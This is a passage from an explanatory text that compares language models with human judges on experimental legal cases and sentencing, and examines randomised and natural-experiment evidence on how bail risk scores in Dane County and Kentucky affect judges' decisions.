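GPT-4o's adherence to precedent had limits, since it still upheld three quarters of the convictions that precedent favoured reversing. Posner and Saran suspect it was biased towards upholding convictions, which is what real appeal courts usually do. A judge could also depart from the designated answer without breaking any rule, because the earlier decision was persuasive, not binding. Remorse might even bear on what the officer had intended.

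Overall, GPT-4o ruled more like the law students than like the judges. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that it was worse at judging than the human judges, since otherwise students would make better judges than professionals. That inference is shaky because students may be better at applying an unfamiliar precedent in a short exercise but worse at the rest of a judge's job. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did.

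Changing the instructions did not make the model rule as the judges had. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges often consider sympathy, the defendant's character still had no measurable effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should depart from rules when fairness or policy calls for it. The model upheld the repentant man's conviction every time and added policy reasons for doing so.

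Most newer models gave similar results. In 12 of 14 reruns with other models or settings, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. The rates at which Gemini 3 Pro, Google's model from November 2025, upheld the conviction differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o, although Gemini had also received the full texts.

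Because war crimes appeals are unusual, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism*. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given this case to 61 federal judges in 2017 and 2018. A woman is badly hurt while a friend is driving, and a court has valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

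The 2 × 2 × 2 design varies three features of the case, which makes eight versions. The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas while the driver and the injured woman both lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The more sympathetic party is either the woman or the driver. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota's flexible standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, received the same materials as the judges and decided each version 25 times.

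| Court and legal test | Judges giving the designated answer | GPT-5 runs giving it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming, fixed rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota, flexible standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree. The judges' 52% is close to chance, but it may understate how often they ruled lawfully. Nearly four fifths of them faced the flexible standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that the designated answer was the only lawful one under it. That standard also counts where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred. A judge who gave these places more weight than the parties' home state may have been using the discretion that the standard allows.

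Posner and Saran also object more broadly that a judge who departs from the letter of the law to prevent an injustice may be doing her job. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, though it was the designated answer in 46%. The gap is consistent with reluctance to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two thirds, but with so few judges it could also be due to chance.

The judges' written reasons help to separate discretion from error. Of the 26 who departed from the designated answer in South Dakota, 14 made a legal error by counting the driver's move to another state after the accident and concluding that the parties had no common home. In Wyoming, two of the three departures relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. If those two and the other 12 in South Dakota were all proper, the judges decided 46 of 61 cases acceptably, or 75%. A fair figure for them therefore probably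 lies between 52% and 75%, well below GPT-5's. The judges had 50 minutes each and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

Posner and Saran compare GPT-5's 200 runs to repeated answers from one individual, so the runs are not equivalent to rulings from 200 judges. All of them concern a single case in eight versions. Posner doubts that models will replace judges soon, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on his April 2026 lecture.

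Results on the car accident case varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, from earlier in 2025, scored 92% and GPT-4o 90%. Of three models released in April 2025, o4-mini scored 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75% and GPT-4.1 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where both people lived, which was correct in the South Dakota versions but not in the Wyoming ones. It would have scored 100% on a test that used only the South Dakota versions.

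Judges also have to explain their decisions. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's one-paragraph reasons clear and accurate, but a full judgment is harder to write. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experts graded models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Three models scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 got 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) got 30 and the Polish model Bielik got 8. The graders said GPT-4.1's ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is a serious flaw in a draft because a busy judge could miss the errors.

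### Distance from the average judge

Sentencing law usually permits a range, so experimenters can't designate one correct number of years. A University of Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), used judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The researchers gave two fictional cases, involving rape and violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and all the models deviated less from the judges' average than the judges did. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence but conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

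This benchmark counts all disagreement among judges as error, so a model can beat the judges without considering the facts of a case. Suppose five judges give a robber 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6, and the judges are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 years away from it, or 2.4 years on average. A model that always gives 7 years is only 1 year away, so it scores much better than the judges.

The Haifa researchers argue that a model that beats this standard is closer to any plausible correct sentence. That is true of a model that matches the judges' average exactly, because the average of several sentences is never further from the right sentence than those sentences are on average. But a model that only comes close to the average can be less accurate than the judges. The five judges miss by 3.4 years on average whether the right sentence is 9 years or 3, while the model misses by 2 years in the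 first case and 4 in the second. Whether the model is more accurate therefore depends on the right sentence, which nobody knows.

The finding about consistency doesn't depend on the benchmark, and consistency has some value of its own. Two people who commit the same crime should not get 2 years and 10 years because they had different judges. However, if a model consistently gives 7 years for that crime and that is too harsh, every defendant will get too harsh a sentence.

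A model's distance from the average human response can also make it look worse than it is, because individual people differ from that average too. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put disputed questions of interpretation to people and models, and the models missed the average human response by about 20 to 24 percentage points. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed his data and found that the typical respondent missed it by 21 to 23 points. GPT-4.1 was slightly closer than the typical respondent, at 19.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) was about as far away, at 22.9.

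Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, offer a method for cases with no single correct answer. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared how people, including judges, and models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) respond when a legal rule conflicts with justice. People balanced the two. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the rules. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Comparing averages can miss such differences, because a model could match the judges' average sentence in two cases and still respond to a mitigating fact in a way that few judges would.

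### Agreement with past rulings

Models can be tested against past rulings, which are plentiful and come from real courtrooms. A Haifa pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), found a strong correlation between models' sentences and those courts had imposed. The models' sentences were also about as severe as the courts', which correlation alone doesn't show, because a model that doubled every sentence would still correlate perfectly. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data in October 2024 as *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, so the models are at least two years old. The file is only 4.4 kilobytes, so the sample can't have been large.

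Another pilot from Haifa, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases. The models agreed with the human decisions in 56% to 68% of cases, and leaned towards rehabilitation. As with a risk score's accuracy, these agreement rates mean little unless one knows how often always refusing parole would have matched the human decisions.

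Agreement also depends on which cases the researchers choose. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 model summarise each case, change the names and present both sides' arguments with equal strength. Then they asked three models from late 2024 which party should win. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.4%.

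These results are close to a coin toss, but low agreement was almost inevitable because the cases had divided the judges too and the summaries deliberately balanced the arguments. The models agreed with one another much more often, in 70% to 79% of cases. This may be because the summaries pushed them toward the same rulings or because they were trained on similar texts. Either way, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

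The more basic problem is that this benchmark treats past rulings as correct. Suppose courts have for years given men from one neighbourhood an extra 12 months for the same offence. A model that copies this habit would score higher than one that avoids it. The model may also have been trained on the real ruling and be reproducing its outcome, so Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names.

### Asking the same question again

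Researchers can test a model's consistency without a benchmark. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* points out that a legal conclusion shouldn't change because the same information comes in a different order. It also shouldn't change when the same question is repeated word for word. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this by asking each of their 500 questions 20 times, with the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) set to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner.

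| Model | Version | Questions with unstable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 50.4% |

They also tested o1, whose temperature users could not lower, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%). The cause may be tiny rounding differences that arise when calculations run in a different order or on different servers, but only the companies running the models could check. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

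This definition treats a model whose answers split 19 to 1 as just as unstable as one whose answers split 10 to 10, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's splits were close to 19 to 1. There is also no human figure for comparison, because a judge asked the same question 20 times would remember what she said the first time.

A language model can show similar average effects when an experiment is repeated, even though an individual defendant might get a different ruling. Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o decisions in the war crimes case using the same seeds, which are numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable. The effects of precedent and sympathy were much the same, but 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

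This is compatible with the Haifa finding that models sentence consistently. A small variation in a model's answers, such as between 6 years and 6 years and 3 months, still looks consistent in sentencing, but an equally small variation in how it assesses a lawsuit will sometimes change which party it names as the winner.

Rewording a question is a harder test of a model's consistency than repeating it. Choi had a model write 2,000 rephrasings of each of five disputed questions and put them to GPT-4.1. According to *Generative Gap Filling*, the verdict changed on at most 3% of the rephrasings for two questions, 2% to 9% for a third, 28% to 52% for a fourth and 31% to 47% for the fifth. All five questions came from the most contested kind of appeal, so some of the changes may reflect real ambiguity. But a court has to name a winner, and a party who controlled the wording could keep rephrasing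 the question until the model gave the answer they wanted.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is relatively robust to rewording in reasoning mode, though its answers still match human judgments of meaning poorly. GPT-4.1's results in Wyoming also show that stable answers can still be wrong.

Most of these figures describe models that a court would no longer choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro (both November 2025) are among the newest models that researchers have tested as judges. All three are among the 20 model set-ups in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), in which models ruled after hearing other models act as advocates. No published comparison with human judges appears to cover a model from late 2026. Newer models probably do at least as well on cases with a designated answer, where GPT-5 and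 Gemini 3 Pro already scored 100%. They are not necessarily fairer, since *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that neither a model's release date nor its size significantly affected its fairness in judicial decisions.

Testing a new model on the car accident case would take little work because the judges' answers already exist. Posner and Saran checked that GPT-5 could not identify the experiment from its materials. A model trained after they published might identify it and reproduce the designated answers from its training data, so anyone who repeats the test should at least change the names, the sums and the details of the accident.

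## Randomising whether a bail judge sees the score

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the city of Madison, tested the PSA in real bail hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court received a printout of the person's PSA scores in only about half of the hearings. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2022), Imai, Jiang and colleagues call it the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA, helped fund the research, though the results were not favourable to the PSA.

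### Odd and even case numbers

The trial covered people who were still in jail at their first hearing. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Assessors on the county's staff calculated scores for every eligible person, but their software let them print the scores only if the case number was even. If Pruitt's case number had ended in 5, his scores would have been in the assessors' system, but nobody in the courtroom would have seen them.

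The Lab's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), explains that this rule was easy to police because everyone at the hearing could see the case number and knew whether there should be a printout. The rule also produced similar groups. The average age was 33.8 with the printout and 33.6 without, and about 70% of cases in each group involved a felony charge.

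Commissioners, judicial officers who handle first hearings, made the decisions, and one of them, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. A hearing usually took three to seven minutes. With or without the printout, Hanson had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and could look up the person's Wisconsin court record. He also heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, who might mention the person's job, family or years in the county.

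The printout added the two six-point scores, the violence flag, the age and criminal history behind them, and a recommendation. Both lawyers got copies, and Hanson often asked them to explain why they wanted something different from the recommendation. So the trial measured the effect of providing the printout, including any effect it had through the lawyers' arguments. This is an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned a tool whether or not anyone uses it.

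The recommendation came from the county's own grid, the Decision Making Framework, which combined the scores with other information, such as the type of charge. Each recommendation was either a signature bond or one of three grades of cash bail. Some of these four categories had few cases, so the researchers merged the three grades and compared signature bond with cash bail.

Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and at recent missed dates, then at pending cases, then at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He gave the recommendation less weight than the scores because he doubted that the grid was based on evidence. The published analyses measure the printout's influence mainly by agreement with the recommendation, so they could miss the influence of the scores on a judge who departs from the grid.

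### Decisions moved, but the total did not

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 hearings from the interim data, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. An earlier version of the paper (2024) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those that nobody in court saw.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
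| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) without the printout and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) with it. The rise of 5.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the comparison group, a researcher might have reported that the judge followed the tool three times out of four, even though most of that agreement would have happened without the printout.

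The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% without the printout to 25.6% with it, because the changes went in both directions. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, he imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. A study that measured only the overall rate would have found no effect, although the printout changed at least one decision in 18. The true number may be higher, because any decisions that moved away from the recommendation cancel out some of those that moved towards it.

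Even when he had the printout, the judge often overrode the grid's recommendations, giving signature bonds to 48% of the people for whom it recommended cash bail.

Greiner and colleagues also found, in the larger interim sample of 2,262 arrests, that the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had the printout, and the effect was strong. The judge may have treated similar people more alike, which would be fairer even if his forecasts were no better. Less variation alone cannot show this, because a judge who treated everyone the same would also vary less.

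### Comparing error rates when some outcomes are missing

Whether the changed decisions were better depends on how people would have behaved if released, which in this trial means released on a signature bond. The misclassification rate is the share of cases in which the decision did not fit that behaviour. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or by demanding cash from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records show the first kind of error but not the second, because of the selective labels problem.

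Randomisation offers a way round this. In each group,

misclassification rate = P(signature bond, misconduct) + P(cash bail, would have behaved)

where P is the share of all cases in the group. Everyone who would have behaved got either cash bail or a signature bond, so

P(cash bail, would have behaved) = P(would have behaved) − P(signature bond, behaved)

Nobody knows P(would have behaved). But it depends on the people arrested, not on what the judge decided, and the odd-even rule gave both groups the same mix of people, apart from chance. It is therefore the same unknown number in both groups, and it disappears when one rate is subtracted from the other:

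change in misclassification rate = change in P(signature bond, misconduct) − change in P(signature bond, behaved)

Researchers can count everything on the right-hand side, so they can calculate how much more or less often the judge was wrong with the printout than without it, but not how often he was wrong in either group.

Imai and colleagues published the necessary counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, with a new arrest as the misconduct.

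| | Without printout | With printout | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 of 943 (22.38%) | 202 of 948 (21.31%) | −1.07 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 of 943 (52.39%) | 503 of 948 (53.06%) | +0.67 points |

The change in the misclassification rate is −1.07 − 0.67, or −1.74 points, which would mean about 17 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000. But the margin of error on this simple calculation is about 7 points either way, so the printout could have prevented 90 errors per 1,000 or added more than 50. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used the updated data and adjusted for people's backgrounds, also found no significant change in the misclassification rate or in either kind of error. The trial detected no improvement in accuracy, but it can't rule one out.

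The choice of outcome matters too. Wisconsin law limits the amount of bail to what is needed to make sure the person comes to court, and Hanson concentrated on that risk. If he demanded cash from someone who would have skipped the next hearing but committed no crime, the calculation above counts his decision as a mistake. The 2024 version of the paper also tested missed court dates and violent arrests and found no significant improvement there either. Its figures for missed court need some caution, however, because the share of people recorded as missing court was 29% in Imai and colleagues' data and 18% after an update that the later paper calls slight.

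The misclassification rate also did not change significantly for white people, non-white people, men or women taken separately. Imai and colleagues did see a possible difference between the sexes in the judge's decisions. Women got signature bonds in 79% of cases without the printout and 84% with it, while men got them in 74% without it and 72% with it. The judge already seemed to be harsher on men than on women of similar estimated risk, so if the difference is real, the printout widened that gap. The sample included only 400 women, so the difference may well be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the printout affected racial differences.

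### Could the recommendation do better alone?

A judge made the decision in every case in the trial. Researchers can still put limits on how well the recommendations would have performed on their own, because they know what was recommended in each case. When the recommendation matches the judge's decision, both are right or both are wrong, so only the cases where they differ affect the comparison.

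In 195 of the 943 hearings without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail. The records show how these people behaved. If 60 of them had a new arrest, following the recommendation would have meant demanding cash needlessly from the other 135. In another 89 hearings, the judge demanded cash when the recommendation was a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved on a signature bond, so anywhere from 0 to 89 of them might have had a new arrest.

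| Errors in the 284 disagreements | Judge | Recommendation alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless cash bail | 0 to 89 | 135 |
| Signature bond followed by a new arrest | 60 | 0 to 89 |

Even under the assumption most favourable to it, following the recommendation would have led to 46 more needless demands for cash than the judge made. Whether it would also have led to more errors in total depends on how many of the 89 would have had a new arrest. If none would have, the total is 135 errors under the recommendation and 149 for the judge. If all would have, it is 224 under the recommendation and 60 for the judge.

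Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds in this way from the real outcomes. They used both halves of the trial to narrow the bounds. People with a signature-bond recommendation were the same mix in each half, so the conduct seen in one half limits what is possible in the other. The results followed the pattern in the example. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced significantly more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, overall and among men and non-white people. The two generally showed no clear difference in signature bonds followed by a new arrest. When new arrests were the outcome, the recommendation's total error rate was clearly higher than the judge's only among non-white people. The paper's conclusion that the tool alone is less accurate than the judge therefore rests mostly on the finding that the tool would impose needless cash bail more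 often.

Whether harshness is a fault depends on how bad each kind of error is. The judge did better overall than the recommendation if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better, and they don't favour the recommendation at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The estimates that Chouldechova cites, which treat missing a reoffender as the worse error, correspond to ratios below 0.4. Someone who accepts those estimates can't tell from this trial whether the judge or the recommendation was better.

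The same method works for any system that can be run on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it with Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each person and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too chose cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, in every group they examined. Llama 3 is old, and it had neither the police officer's account nor the lawyers' arguments, so we can learn little from the result about how a current model would do with the full file.

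They also searched for a rule about when to show the judge the recommendation. The best simple rule was to show it only when the scores for missing court and new arrests were both fairly high and the violence flag was on, though Hanson had little faith in that flag. Compared with never showing the recommendation, this rule would reduce the misclassification rate by about one percentage point.

### The full results

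*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report to the county, which covers all 30 months of cases and follows each person for two years. In this larger data set, the printout again moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The summary gives figures for people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6.

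| Decision for people with a score of 5 | Without printout | With printout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. So for this group, the printout mainly led judges to set small amounts of cash bail instead of signature bonds.

None of this had a detectable effect on defendants' later outcomes. In cases with the printout, 28% of people had a new arrest before their case ended, against 27% without it. The final report also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness. However, it did not make every interim finding more certain. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2025 paper still uses the interim data, which cover about 40% of the cases enrolled,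 and presents its results as an illustration of the method, so the evidence on accuracy is more limited than the evidence on decisions and conduct.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations for the lack of effect. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where the share who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. The data cover only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so the judge's own choices may have made the rise look smaller.

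The other possibility is that bail itself made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way. Suppose the printout changes 13 decisions in every 100, as it did for people with a score of 5, and bail alters the conduct of 5% of the people affected. Then fewer than one person in 100 behaves differently, even if every change is towards cash bail. A trial of this size could not detect that, so the flat arrest rate may be better evidence about bail than about the printout.

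This also exposes a weakness in the misclassification rate. It treats cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would have a new arrest on a signature bond, even if they would also have one after paying cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the correct decision may depend on what the person would do under both decisions, but measuring that requires stronger assumptions.

Dane County began printing the scores for all eligible people in custody on 3 January 2020, before these findings were available, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the hoped-for improvements did not appear, but notes that the study found no harm. It says commissioners may still use the scores.

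### Blinding, learning and the single judge

For P(would have behaved) to cancel, the printout must affect people's conduct only by changing the judge's bail decision. Randomisation alone does not guarantee this. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this assumption single-blinding, meaning that the arrested person does not know whether the judge has the printout.

Greiner and colleagues' account of the hearings suggests that this often failed. Hanson usually mentioned the scores when he announced his decision, with the arrested person in the room, and if he forgot, the assessor often brought them up. A person who hears that he is likely to miss court might take more care to turn up, or might stop trying. Imai and colleagues think that people would not care about the printout, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

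The printout could also affect new arrests without changing the bail decision. When Hanson referred someone to the county's Pretrial Services office, he rarely specified how closely to supervise them. The office used the recommended supervision level when there was a printout and its own judgment when there wasn't. Suppose the recommended levels worked better and prevented ten new arrests among people on signature bonds. Ten people would move from the first row of the table of new arrests to the second, and the calculated misclassification rate would fall by 20 in 948, or 2.1 percentage points. That is more than the whole estimated effect, without any improvement in bail decisions.

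The comparison also assumes that a printout in one case does not influence decisions in others. Hanson said that as he got to know the system, he became better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the trial understated the printout's effect. When someone was arrested more than once, he might also remember their record from an earlier printout. Restricting the analysis to first arrests avoids this second problem, but he could still guess scores from his experience with the system.

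Imai and colleagues looked for such spillover across 274 hearing dates by testing whether the share of cases with a printout on one date was related to decisions on the next. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.71), but their simulations showed that the test would reliably detect only a large effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7 when all of the previous date's cases had printouts rather than none. The test also covered only influence from one hearing date to the next, so it would not detect a judge gradually absorbing the scoring system over a year.

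Although there were many cases, few people decided them, so the margins of error describe what might happen with other defendants in front of much the same decision-maker, not with other judges. Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When the researchers asked how he would react if it had no effect on conduct or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished". He also already considered most of the facts behind the scores. A judge who normally skips the criminal record might learn more from the printout, while one who distrusts scores might ignore it.

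## Reading bail records for changed decisions and useful overrides

Few courts will randomise whether a judge sees a score, as the Dane County trial did using the last digit of the case number. But a new law or a cut-off in a scoring table sometimes creates a natural experiment, and researchers can use ordinary court records to estimate what the advice changed. These studies can cover many more cases and judges than the trial did, though each depends on an assumption that randomisation would have made unnecessary.

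### Before and after Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants at the bail stage since 1976. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the checklist that the state used from March 2011 to mid-2013. It had 12 questions and a maximum of 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, while an earlier missed court date and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Pruitt would get 9 points for his pending theft charge and his missed date, or 12 if nobody could verify his address and income. Either total would make him a moderate risk.

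A pretrial officer, who is a court employee, interviewed the defendant, worked out the risk score and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not have to until House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

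The simplest way to measure the effect of such a law is to compare decisions before and after it. Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, published a study of the Kentucky reform in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and it rose more among people with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways".

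A before-and-after comparison assumes that decisions would have stayed the same without the law. It can mislead if release rates were already rising or if the mix of defendants changed when the law took effect. The mix was a problem in Kentucky. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. If fewer people with minor charges reach the jail, the remaining defendants face more serious charges on average, and judges will release a smaller share of them even if their habits stay the same. The 13 points are best read as the effect of the whole package of changes, not of the score alone.

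The decline is also hard to interpret because Kentucky switched to the PSA in 2013, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, so by 2016 judges were hearing the results of a different tool. Judges' return to old habits may explain the whole decline, or the new tool may have contributed. Either way, a study that stopped after the first few months would have reported a much larger effect than the lasting one. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

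### Cases with and without a recommendation

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, wanted to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Most courts introduce the two together, but Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011. The checklist stayed the same when the state added the recommendation that month.

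The recommendation covered low- and moderate-risk cases but not high-risk ones. Albright measured how much the rate of release without money bail, which she calls lenient bail, changed in each group, then subtracted the change in the high-risk group from the change in the other, a method called difference-in-differences. If crowded jails had made judges more lenient towards everybody that summer, lenient bail would have risen in the high-risk group too, and the subtraction would remove that effect. She used about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, and dropped offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the group with the recommendation, from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half.

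This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. That assumption is doubtful if they were already drifting apart before it. The design also fails if the law affected the comparison group, for example because judges became harsher on high-risk people to make up for their leniency elsewhere. Albright found no evidence of either problem, but the checklist had been in use for less than 12 weeks when the law took effect, so she had little time to detect an earlier drift.

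The effect was large partly because the legislature recommended leniency far more often than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate bands, where leniency was recommended, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

### Cases on either side of a cut-off

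Researchers can also compare people just on either side of the 14-point cutoff. A person with 13 points got the recommendation and a person with 14 did not, although their predicted risks were almost the same. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the cutoff. To check this, researchers look for other characteristics that change abruptly there, or for an unusually large number of cases just below it, which could mean that staff had been lowering scores to get people the better recommendation.

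In Kentucky, the risk label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, and the share of people with an earlier felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%. Both changes already occurred at that cutoff before the law, so Albright measured the jump in lenient bail there before and after the law and took the difference. She did the same at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

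| Cut-off | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate (13) and high (14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low (5) and moderate (6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 points may still include something besides the recommendation. Since the law made the risk level compulsory, some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. The lower row of the table gives an idea of how many. If every judge had already been using the labels, the jump between low and moderate would have been the same in both periods. It was 7.9 / 9.9, or 80%, as large before the law, which suggests that judges had been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the label was new, and its effect has to come out of the estimate:

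effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

L is the effect of labeling someone near the line "moderate" instead of "high". Before the law, the jump of 6.5 percentage points was 0.8 × L plus any effect of the additional felony convictions, so L is at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 percentage points. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Among people with a score of 14, 16% got lenient bail, so the relative increase was 30% to 40%.

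That range accounts for uncertainty about the label but not for chance variation. The 80% is a ratio of two estimates, and the older one comes from less than three months of cases. Albright's other check, which doesn't rely on the 80% figure, looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had zero risk points. A judge can see that such people are low risk with little help from a label, yet their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more than the high-risk group's, from a base of 66%.

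### The cost of a visible mistake

If a recommendation only told judges how risky someone was, it should have changed little in Kentucky, where most judges already knew. Albright proposes that it changed the consequences judges faced for a mistake. A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame for a mistaken release with the legislature.

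In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

chance of jail × cost of jailing < chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

Suppose Pruitt has a 90% chance of staying in jail if the judge demands $2,000, and a 30% chance of missing court if she doesn't. Jailing him causes her 1 unit of discomfort, and a visible mistake causes her 4. She compares an expected discomfort of 0.9 with one of 1.2 and demands the money. If the recommendation reduces the discomfort from a visible mistake to 2 but leaves her forecast at 30%, she compares 0.9 with 0.6 and sends him home.

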